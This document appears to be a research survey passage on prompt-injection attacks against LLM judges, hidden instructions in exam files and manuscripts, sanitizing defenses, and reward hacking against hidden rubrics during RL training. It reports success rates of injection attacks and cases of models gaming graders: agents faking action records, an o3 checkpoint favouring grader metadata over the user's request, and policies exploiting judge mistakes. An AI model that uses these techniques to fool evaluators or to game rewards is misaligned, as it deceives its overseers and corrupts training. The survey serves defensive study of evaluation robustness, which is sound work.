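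Maloyan and Namiot published the most detailed comparison of attacks on LLM judges and defenses against them. They tried four attacks on five judges, using 50 prompts from each of four tasks. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, presents the same results with wider margins of error.

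The first attack was a plain command to give a specific score. The second put a long string of rare words before the command, a technique from the winning entry in a Kaggle competition that asked for essays that would make LLM judges disagree. The third put relevant text and a formatting break before the command. The fourth was an evolutionary search that started with 50 candidate texts, kept the best, and mutated and recombined them for 20 generations, using up to 1,000 queries to the judge per attack.

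| Judge | Plain command (%) | Rare words first (%) | Misdirection (%) | Automated search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5 | 48.7 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 42.9 |

The margins of error are about six or seven points. The rare words made the command less effective on every judge, so the competition's winning trick does not seem to be what makes an injection work. Size alone gave little protection, since the two Gemma models were almost equally vulnerable to the search.

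These rates are much higher than in the study of the two 3-billion-parameter judges, where a plain request to choose the target answer flipped only about 5% of verdicts. As controls, that study also tested random text of the same length, which flipped 1.2% to 1.5%, and the shuffled tokens of a successful attack, which flipped about 3%, so the order of the tokens accounted for most of the attack's effect.

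The two studies measured success differently. The smaller one counted only verdicts that changed in favor of the attacked answer, and its judges always compared two answers. An earlier study in the survey found that judges giving absolute scores were much easier to fool than judges comparing pairs. A single phrase can raise any score, but in a comparison it has to make the judge favor the answer containing it, whether that answer comes first or second. A carefully designed text can still do this, as the AlpacaEval null model showed.

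Maloyan and Namiot then tested defenses against the automated search. The thesis compares the results with the 73.8% success rate on Gemma 3 4B without any defense.

| Defense | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8 |
| Classifier trained on 10,000 hostile and harmless prompts | 67.5 |
| Filter for common injection phrases | 63.7 |
| Perplexity check with GPT-2 | 58.4 |
| All three together | 42.1 |
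| Committee of three judges | 39.4 |
| Committee of five judges | 26.8 |
| Committee of seven judges | 19.3 |

Given the margins of error, the classifier may not have helped. The committees, which used different models and decided by majority vote, did much better. But a vote doesn't help if the attack usually succeeds against each member. The search succeeded against the five judges in the first table 59% of the time on average, and if judges made independent errors at that rate, a majority would be wrong more often than a single judge.

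The thesis suggests that committees worked because an attack tuned to one model transfers only partly to others. Between the open models, 50.5% to 62.6% of attacks transferred. If so, the 19.3% applies to an attacker who does not know or cannot query the whole committee. It is less informative about a policy rewarded by the committee's vote, since training would favor texts that fool the majority.

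### Judges of 2026

Subramanian's November 2026 study is the best available test of recent frontier judges. Each judge compared a correct answer with an incorrect one on 300 items from two existing benchmarks. The study then appended one of three fixed texts to the incorrect answer: the note to the evaluator, the fake system message, or a plain claim that the answer was correct. The table gives the note's success rate, which is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong.

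| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Jev 1.14 | 23.3 |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 77.3 |

The test had so few items that the first four judges differ by only a handful of verdicts. But they resisted the attacks far better than the small judges did, and far better than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, though those two faced different attacks and tasks. Frontier models have become much better at resisting simple injections, and a developer who uses a small judge to save money may lose most of that protection.

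The injected text affected how the frontier judges graded. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the incorrect answers included the note, which suggests that it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. That is sensible, but it makes the test easier, because the study added the texts only to incorrect answers. A judge that penalized every answer with such a note would get a perfect score. The test can't show whether these judges would also reject a correct answer that contained one.

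The three texts were also fixed in advance, with no search to adapt them to the judges. The AlpacaEval constant answer failed against the Llama judges until an automated search improved it. The results for the frontier judges may therefore be weak evidence of how those judges would grade texts optimized against them.

### An outside attacker and a policy in training

Someone who wants to cheat a leaderboard or get a paper past an automated reviewer may know a lot about prompt injection and may practice on a similar judge, but often gets only one attempt at the real one. A judge that resists 98% of injections is therefore a serious obstacle. David C also points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so logs of failed attempts can reveal them early.

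A policy in training gets far more attempts than the evolutionary search, which had a budget of 1,000 queries per attack. In each run by Lyu and colleagues, the judge scored 76,800 answers. Each reward also changes the policy, making it more likely to repeat a text that worked. In their main runs, a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time it met their definition of exploitation.

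However, a policy can learn to exploit a pattern only if it sometimes writes it, and Lyu and colleagues' small policy almost never wrote any of the 14 patterns on its own. An outside attacker can start with the best published injection, but this policy would have had to find one by chance. More capable policies may not have to, because their training data describes prompt injection. The agents in the Hugging Face incident faked records of their own actions because they expected a language model to check them.

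Their exposure measure gives a rough idea of how well a judge has to resist injections. Suppose a policy includes an injection in 4% of its 256 answers per step and the judge accepts 2.3% of those, the rate at which the note reversed Haiku's verdicts. The judge then rewards about 0.24 injections per step. No policy in the main runs exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. At the same frequency, an injection would have to work about 19% of the time to reach that level. Training could narrow this gap, because some variants of the injection will work better than others and training favors those.

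Training also changes how a developer should use a detector. If flagged answers get no reward, the detector becomes part of the grader, and the policy learns to write injections that the detector misses. A detector that alerts the developer without affecting the reward doesn't create this pressure. If it catches at least some of the early attempts, the developer can stop the run and inspect the answers.

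Random markers are better suited to training than most of these measures, because the policy can't learn to predict them. A secret but fixed template gives less protection, since the policy can find out from its rewards which imitations work.

### A judge that obeys only its template

If all these defenses worked perfectly, the judge would take its instructions only from the template and treat everything in the answer as material to grade. The verdict would then depend on how good the rubric is and how well the judge applies it.

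A judge that follows its instructions perfectly would also follow a bad rubric. Al Masoud and colleagues used an automated search to make small edits to a judge's rubric while keeping the judge's results on a validation benchmark acceptable. On other questions, the judge's accuracy fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the edited rubrics as better than the originals, so a human review might not have caught the change.

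Even with a sound rubric, the judge can misjudge the answer. With no injected text, Opus 5.5 chose the wrong answer on 5.3% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons. That is more than ten times the rate at which the note reversed its correct verdicts. Haiku 5.5 was wrong on 29.9%. For these judges, ordinary mistakes now cause far more wrong verdicts than simple injections do, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes too.

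Subramanian also gave the judges pairs with a fake reference to a book, a web page or a quotation added to the worse answer. This changed about 30% of the generative judges' verdicts, including those of Opus 5.5. The figures for quotations are unreliable because most of those edits also changed the substance of the answer. A fake book reference contains no instruction, so a judge can follow its template exactly and still count the reference in the answer's favor.

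## Cleaning and trimming the answer before the judge reads it

Sanitizing means removing, rewriting or extracting parts of an answer before the judge sees it. With markers or special training, a dangerous sentence stays in the judge's input, and the defense works only if the judge treats it as material to grade. A sanitizer takes the sentence out, so it can't affect the verdict, but it has to select what to remove before anyone has graded the answer. The mildest filters delete only formatting, and the strictest give the judge only a few extracted facts.

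### Markup and invisible characters

A short program can delete formatting codes, control characters and zero-width characters from an answer. It follows fixed rules, so it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection the way a language model is.

Deleting the formatting also removes a known bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, but the other four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik recommends putting all answers in the same format before judging, but did not test this.

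Formatting can also carry meaning. A filter that deletes superscript codes turns 10⁶ into 106, and one that deletes leading spaces breaks a Python program. If the question asked for a table and the filter removes table formatting, the judge can't tell whether the answer had one. The null model's answer imitated AlpacaEval's template with punctuation that also appears in ordinary code, so a filter strict enough to stop it would damage many legitimate answers.

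Stripping the markup leaves plain text in place, including statements that could bias the judge. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests judges by attaching fixed statements of this kind to an answer, for example about its prestige or popularity. The answer itself doesn't change, so any change in the score is a bias.

### Instructions hidden in exam files

A PDF can contain text that a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. Software that extracts the text often ignores its color, so the model receives these letters like any others. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Easily Fooled?* with exam files containing one or two trivial arithmetic questions. At the top of each file, they put a line in either white or black telling the model to skip the question and give a particular answer.

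In one file, the question was 1 + 2 and the correct choice was C. The line called for an incorrect answer in five cases, and the table shows how many times each model gave that answer.

| Model | White text | Black text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0 | 0 |

These are tiny numbers, and the models were answering questions, not grading answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also obeyed the black text in a true-or-false file. DeepSeek-V3's results are still informative because it is a text-only model and can't see color. If it had received the white line, it should have treated it like the black one, so the software that read the file had probably dropped the white text. If so, DeepSeek-V3 resisted the hidden instructions only because the file reader had removed them.

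Developers can get the same protection deliberately by rendering the document as an image and reading the text from it. Guo and colleagues gave the models screenshots of two of the files, and none of the models detected the white text. But rendering leaves the black text visible, and DeepSeek-V3 followed its instructions every time.

Rendering also loses legitimate content that is not visible on the page, such as spreadsheet formulas, link targets and image descriptions for blind readers. Text recognition can misread small subscripts. A developer who needs that content can instead compare the text in the file with the text on the rendered page and inspect any differences. The literature review in *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about AI-written peer reviews, describes a defense that treats a mismatch as a sign of hidden content and passes that content to a detector.

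### Instructions hidden in research papers

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers in July 2025. Some only asked for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation. The count comes from searches for known phrases, so it would miss instructions with different wording. It also excludes papers sent to conferences but not posted publicly.

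The simplest of these instructions may not have achieved much. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added such an instruction to two papers that the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected, then asked GPT-4o for reviews. GPT-4o ignored the request not to mention weaknesses. The request for a positive review had no measurable effect because GPT-4o already rated both papers very highly. Other hidden text did work, producing a score of 10 out of 10 in 30% of cases in the tests in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025). An author can also refine the hidden instruction before submitting the paper. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) demonstrates an attack that rewrites the instruction until a simulated reviewer gives the paper a 10.

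Conferences responded mainly with rules. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that ICLR's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which ICML compared its two 2026 policies on reviewers' use of language models. One banned the models, and the other let reviewers use privacy-compliant ones to understand a paper and polish a review. Both made reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews.

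ICML's chairs also announced that the material sent to reviewers would carry hidden watermarks to help detect AI-assisted reviews, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). That paper applies the same idea to homework by hiding a message in the assignment, which reaches the chatbot if a student pastes the text but not if the student retypes it. A filter that strips hidden text from papers could remove such a watermark along with any instructions an author hid there.

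Misconduct rules can deter an author, who has a reputation to lose, but there is no equivalent deterrent for a model being trained, which responds only to its reward.

### Passing on only the final answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can give the judge only the final answer, so the reasoning can't influence the verdict.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges assess answers with and without the reasoning. The judges had no reference answer and gave their verdicts immediately. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the paper's figures and cover 500 factual questions. One set of answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the other from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1.

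| Judge | Qwen's answers only (%) | With Qwen's reasoning (%) | DeepSeek's answers only (%) | With DeepSeek's reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 23 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 17 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 18 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 12 | 63 |

The small model's reasoning helped two of the strong judges reject wrong answers, apparently because they could detect the errors in it. DeepSeek's reasoning made every judge much worse, including DeepSeek itself. The DeepSeek case is closer to training a frontier model, where the judge may be no more capable than the policy.

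On 140 answers to harder maths problems, half of them wrong, showing the reasoning lowered agreement with the correct verdict for five of the six judges. On easy problems, it raised GPT-4o's agreement on DeepSeek's answers from 66.4% to 95.0%, but 95.6% of those answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done slightly better.

An agent's reasoning includes a running commentary on what it is doing. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) used 800 records of agents attempting web tasks and had a model rewrite this commentary, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one task, the agent had to book from March 30 but clicked on March 31. The model rewrote the commentary to say the agent had selected March 30, and the judge changed its verdict from failure to success. Inventing progress raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27 percentage points. Warning the judge not to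 trust the commentary cut the increase to 18 points. Making the commentary sound more confident, without adding new claims, had a smaller effect, typically 5 to 10 points.

Removing the commentary closes this route, but it also lowered the share of successful runs that judges recognized by up to about 13 points. The paper suggests that judges could not interpret the actions without the commentary. *Divergent Paths* (2026), by contrast, predicted an agent's success from a numerical representation of its record and found that adding the reasoning to the actions and their results left accuracy essentially unchanged. That test covered one model on 37 tasks and did not use an LLM judge, so it shows only that the actions can contain enough information, not that a judge will use it.

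A developer should be more careful about removing the actions themselves. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in agents' records, such as a call to the wrong tool, without changing the final reply. A judge that saw only the reply flagged some of the faulty runs, but it flagged the originals just as often because the replies were identical. When the judge saw every step and had to check each one, it told all the faulty runs apart from the originals.

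### Paraphrasing and restyling

A more severe filter uses another language model to paraphrase the answer. This should break attacks that depend on exact characters, such as optimized strings and imitations of the judge template, and it gives all answers a similar style.

But the rewriting model reads the raw answer, so a prompt injection in the answer can target that model too. The injection could tell it to add praise, write a better answer or copy a command for the judge into its output. The attack now has to get through two models, but the first model's task is harder than the judge's because it outputs free text rather than a score. Even without an attack, the rewriting model may correct a mistake in the answer, and the policy then gets credit for a correction it did not make.

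Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested how rewriting affects a judge's preference for its own answers. Five judges each compared their own answer to a reading-comprehension question with another model's. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it. But when the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, it chose its own wrong answer more often.

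Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style differences are removed, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. Paraphrasing can't correct a judge's errors about the content. The size of the original bias is uncertain, because *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that controls reduced one model's measured self-preference in maths from 46.6% to 18.9%.

Cleaning up an answer doesn't reliably improve the judge's agreement with human graders. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student maths solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points. The true benefit may be even smaller, because some of the worst errors would probably have shrunk on a second grading even without the rewrite.

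Choosing a standard style can introduce errors because no style is neutral. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) restyled answers for judges that check whether text is safe. A human annotator gave the restyled answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy, while a storytelling style made some judges label more unsafe answers as safe.

Rewriting can also change how certain an answer sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The expressed certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Across all their rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. These rates are uncertain, because another language model measured the changes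 and people often disagreed about the same pairs of original and rewritten text. The distortion was worse when the models always chose the most probable next word, a setting that developers might use to make scores reproducible.

A simple check for preserved meaning may miss this problem. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge found that reworded benchmark questions had kept their meaning in about 99.8% of 2,400 cases. The judge was checking questions, not answers, but the contrast also reflects what each study measured. A rewrite can keep a sentence's topic and main claim while changing "may cause" to "causes", and in a medical answer that change can decide whether the advice is sound.

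No one seems to have measured both how many injections a paraphrasing filter stops and how that same filter changes a judge's agreement with people.

### Extracting claims into a fixed form

The strictest filter replaces the answer with a form that a model or program fills in, and the judge sees only the form. *SGHA* (2026), a system for finding research problems, converts proposals from several systems into the same fields, such as a problem statement and an evaluation plan, and hides which system wrote each proposal. If a proposal has nothing for a field, the field stays empty.

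The protection depends on how narrow the fields are. An instruction can fit in a free-text problem statement but not in a field that accepts only a number. But narrow fields also lose whatever the designer did not anticipate, such as a warning that the question rests on a false premise.

Extraction also adds errors before judging begins. *BiasLab* (2026) uses a language model to sort answers into five categories, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A mistake in converting the labels to scores caused 4.92% of the responses, all in languages other than English, to be scored as neutral when they expressed disagreement. The researchers found and corrected the mistake, but a judge that saw only the converted result could not have detected it.

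Like a paraphraser, an extracting model reads the raw text, so an injected instruction can change what it extracts. It may also add content that the answer lacks, as the judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* probably did with missing final answers. A program that extracts by fixed rules avoids both problems, but it needs answers in a predictable format.

### One wrong answer through every filter

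Suppose the policy answers the bicarbonate question with an embellished version of reply D. The answer opens with "780 mEq in the first four hours" in bold, followed by a line describing the answer as thorough and expert. It then shows the correct multiplication but confidently makes the false claim that replacing the whole deficit in four hours is safe.

| Filter | Bold type | Self-praise | False claim | Grading information lost |
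|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip markup and invisible text | Removed | Stays | Stays | Layout |
| Render the page and read it | Stays | Stays | Stays | Links and other content not on the page |
| Final answer only | Removed | Removed | Stays, as the recommended dose | Formula, working and reasons |
| Paraphrase | Removed | May stay | Stays | Exact wording, often the degree of certainty |
| Extract claims | Removed | Removed | Stays, as the entry for the dose | Anything without a field |

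If the judge sees only the dose, as in the last column, it can award only the rubric's five points for the right dose. Replies A, B and C, which earned 1.00, 0.76 and 0.29, would all earn 0.29, and reply D would drop from 0.29 to 0. The filter would therefore rank the dangerous reply (D) below the bare correct one (C), while the full rubric scored them the same. But the policy would no longer earn a higher score for explaining why a full correction is dangerous.

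No filter in the table removes the false claim, because the claim is the answer to the question. Deleting the dose would leave nothing to grade. A filter that removed only wrong doses would have to check whether the dose is correct, which is the judge's task, and a persuasive answer could mislead it just as easily. A stricter filter can remove more of what might mislead the judge, but it also removes more of what the judge needs.

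During training, the judge scores the cleaned text, but the reward goes to the raw answer. Self-praise that the filter always removes is therefore neither rewarded nor penalized, and it may still appear in the answers users see. A developer can look for such habits by having the judge score a sample of answers both raw and cleaned, without using those scores as rewards. A large gap means that the removed text was affecting the verdict, or that the filter is removing something needed to grade the answer.

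## Hiding the rubric from the policy

Besides using a sanitizer to limit what the judge reads, a developer can leave the rubric out of the policy's prompt. This is the counterpart of held-out tests in a coding benchmark, and it is already common in rubric training. The policy that answered the bicarbonate question, for example, received only the question. Mahmoud and colleagues also withheld the rubric from their policies during training, and still found reward hacking.

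### What a visible rubric gives away

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces a machine-written rubric for a question about what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the joint. A good answer takes a sentence or two, since most cases occur between the ages of 1 and 4. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a third requires each of two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice, and a fourth requires the answer to be brief.

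A policy that could read this list could meet many of the criteria by adding a heading and a few phrases, though it would hardly ever choose that heading without the list. Copying is a bigger problem when a criterion contains the answer. The bicarbonate rubric includes the dose, about 150 mEq, so a policy that saw it could recommend the right dose without knowing any medicine.

A policy can also follow visible criteria instead of the user's request. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a test in which the user asked for an odd number, but metadata revealed that a grader rewarded even ones. A training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 gave an even number. In another case, a model found a grading file in its sandbox and added unrelated code because the file checked for it. The researchers picked these transcripts as striking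 examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Hiding the rubric should work fairly well in an evaluation where each model answers once and learns nothing from its score, but the content of the criteria has to be hidden. On AlpacaEval 2.0, hiding only the exact wording of the judge's template lowered the null model's score by about three points. In training, the policy can still learn about hidden criteria because the reward for each answer depends on them.

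### Eight answers and a hidden criterion

Suppose a rubric has a total weight of 20, and one criterion, with a weight of 2, asks for a closing summary. The policy, which has never seen the rubric, writes eight answers to a question. Each answer meets other criteria worth 12 points, and two happen to end with a summary. The answers are otherwise equally good.

| | Number of answers | Weight met, out of 20 | Reward | Advantage |
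|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a summary | 2 | 14 | 0.70 | +1.62 |
| Without a summary | 6 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.54 |

The mean reward is 0.625 and the sample standard deviation is 0.046, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training makes the two answers with summaries more likely and the other six less likely. After enough questions like this one, the policy will usually write a summary.

Changing the criterion's weight from 2 to 1 or 5 would not change the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and only the summary varies between the answers. Even a minor hidden criterion can therefore have a strong effect when the answers are otherwise alike.

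The policy learns to write more answers like the two that scored well, which is not quite the same as learning the criterion. If those two answers were also longer, training reinforces length too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

$T$ is the average level of a trait, such as the share of answers with a summary, and $s$ is the trait's level in a particular answer. An update multiplies that answer's probability by $\omega_t$. If 25% of answers have summaries, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.3 and that of the rest by 0.9, the share with summaries rises to 32.5%. The increase of 0.075 equals the covariance of $\omega_t$ and $s$. The equation has no term for whether the policy has read the criterion, or whether any criterion mentions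 the trait. In the paper's GRPO experiments, a trait's initial correlation with the reward was associated with whether the trait later became more or less common.

The policy can't learn about a criterion from the rewards if all eight answers meet it or none do. This helps keep the more unusual requirements in the elbow rubric hidden. For example, the policy would almost never write the "Upper Age Limit" heading by chance, and it sees the question only a few times in training.

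Generic criteria don't have this protection. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that many criteria in large datasets are templates, such as a demand for clear language or good organization, that recur across questions. A shortcut that satisfies one of them raises the score on all those questions. These criteria are also the easiest for a policy to meet with formatting alone, so hiding the rubric gives the least protection against the easiest shortcuts.

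### Training against weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues measured what policies learn from a rubric they can't see. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores had no effect on training. The strong judge agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

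Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, the panel rejected most of the policy's apparent new progress. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

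Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes these figures conservative, but random inconsistency in judging inflates them. An inconsistent judge will sometimes credit a criterion it rejected before, even though the answer is no better, and this counts as a new credit. Such reversals might explain some of the high starting level with the weak judge, but they would not by themselves explain the rise.

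The problem also appeared in larger policies. When 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

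The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had gone wrong in 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't say. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. Reply B to the bicarbonate question recommends the lower dose without giving a reason, so a judge that credited it with explaining the caution would make the second mistake.

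The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and stayed nearly constant during training. A policy can benefit from such errors without access to the criteria, just by mentioning many relevant things, some of which the judge will wrongly count as meeting the rubric.

### The self-internalization gap

Checking a training run with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the policy itself. The self-internalization gap measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers have come to resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric.

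At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. The policy then calculates how probable each of those answers is, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. The gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})\,\big]$$

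Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose it is −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it. The gap is then −0.30, so a typical token in these answers is about 74% as probable when the policy can't see the rubric. A gap of zero would mean that seeing the rubric didn't change the answers' probability.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the last checkpoint, so the policy was increasingly writing as if it had read the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, always within 100 steps of the panel's best score, and then leveled off or widened again. The weak judge's own reward kept rising until the end or nearly so, and a developer watching only that reward would not have known to stop.

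These results complicate the case for hiding the rubric. With the strong judge, the policy kept learning more of the hidden rubric as long as it improved, which is what a developer wants if the criteria describe good answers. With the weak judge, the policy stopped getting closer to the rubric and learned more about what the judge would wrongly accept. Hiding the rubric doesn't prevent this, because the judge's mistakes aren't written in it.

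The measure can't detect a fault in the rubric itself, because it compares the policy's answers with the ones the policy would write to satisfy the rubric.

### A strong judge with a one-sided rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found such a fault even in the runs with the strong judge. They had the panel compare the medical policy's answers with the untrained model's. The panel members preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives the average change in their ratings without the rubric.

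| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained policy's answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. LLM judges tend to favor long answers, so this bias can't explain why they preferred the untrained model. With the stronger judge, overall quality declined less than half as much as with the weak judge in medicine, and about a fifth as much in science. But even in the best case, the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

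The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that rule something out or require the judge to check whether a claim is true. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while its rate on the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they did not retrain a policy with rebalanced rubrics.

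A rubric writer can list ten facts that a good answer should include, but not every way an answer could be false, irrelevant or padded. A policy that never sees the rubric can still learn from its rewards that adding material usually raises its score and rarely lowers it.

### Repairing the rubric before training

If the rubric is flawed, a developer can look for answers that exploit it before the policy does. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works much like the hacker and fixer agents for coding benchmarks. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and a repair model revises the rubric to catch it. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It stops after seven rounds, or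 after three in a row without an accepted revision.

In one example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that says Paris is in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks for this error.

A judge using RubricArmor's rubrics gave the higher score to the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer. An answer can be tested, but a described defect may be imaginary, and revising the rubric to fix it can penalize good answers.

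Policies trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. They also led on every score that corrected for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since longer and more heavily formatted answers are common signs of it. The researchers did not track how often the policies exploited the rubrics during training.

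The Paris example also shows why such repairs are never complete. The new criterion catches one false statement about Paris, but the next answer could contain a different one. A criterion that forbids all false statements would cover both, but the judge would have to know which statements are false, and the rubric can't list them all in advance. The repairs also stop when training starts, while the policy keeps changing.

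### Changing the criteria at every step

Yang, Guo and colleagues try to make the rubric a less stable target by randomly dropping a share of the criteria at each training step. They always keep at least three and calculate the reward from those that remain. The method scores all answers to a question on the same subset, because rewards based on different subsets would not be comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so dropping criteria requires no extra judge calls.

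They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks. They call GPT-4o-mini's score the proxy and Claude's the gold score. Claude costs over 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which makes it too expensive to grade every training answer.

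Without dropout, the gold and proxy scores rose together at first. On HealthBench-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. The decline was much steeper on ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics, where the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all those to science questions reached the length limit.

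The researchers argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce this pattern. A harsh judge would score lower throughout, but its scores would not start falling while the other judge's kept rising. They acknowledge that a bias that grows as the policy's style changes could produce the pattern. The empty templates make that explanation less likely.

The table shows the effect of dropout on the 8-billion-parameter policy. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

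| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak gold (%) | HealthBench-Hard, late gold (%) | ResearchQA, peak gold (%) | ResearchQA, late gold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the ResearchQA score late in training by up to 7 points and barely changed the reward on the training questions. But it prevented at most about a quarter of the decline in the gold score. From its peak to step 600, that score fell by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%.

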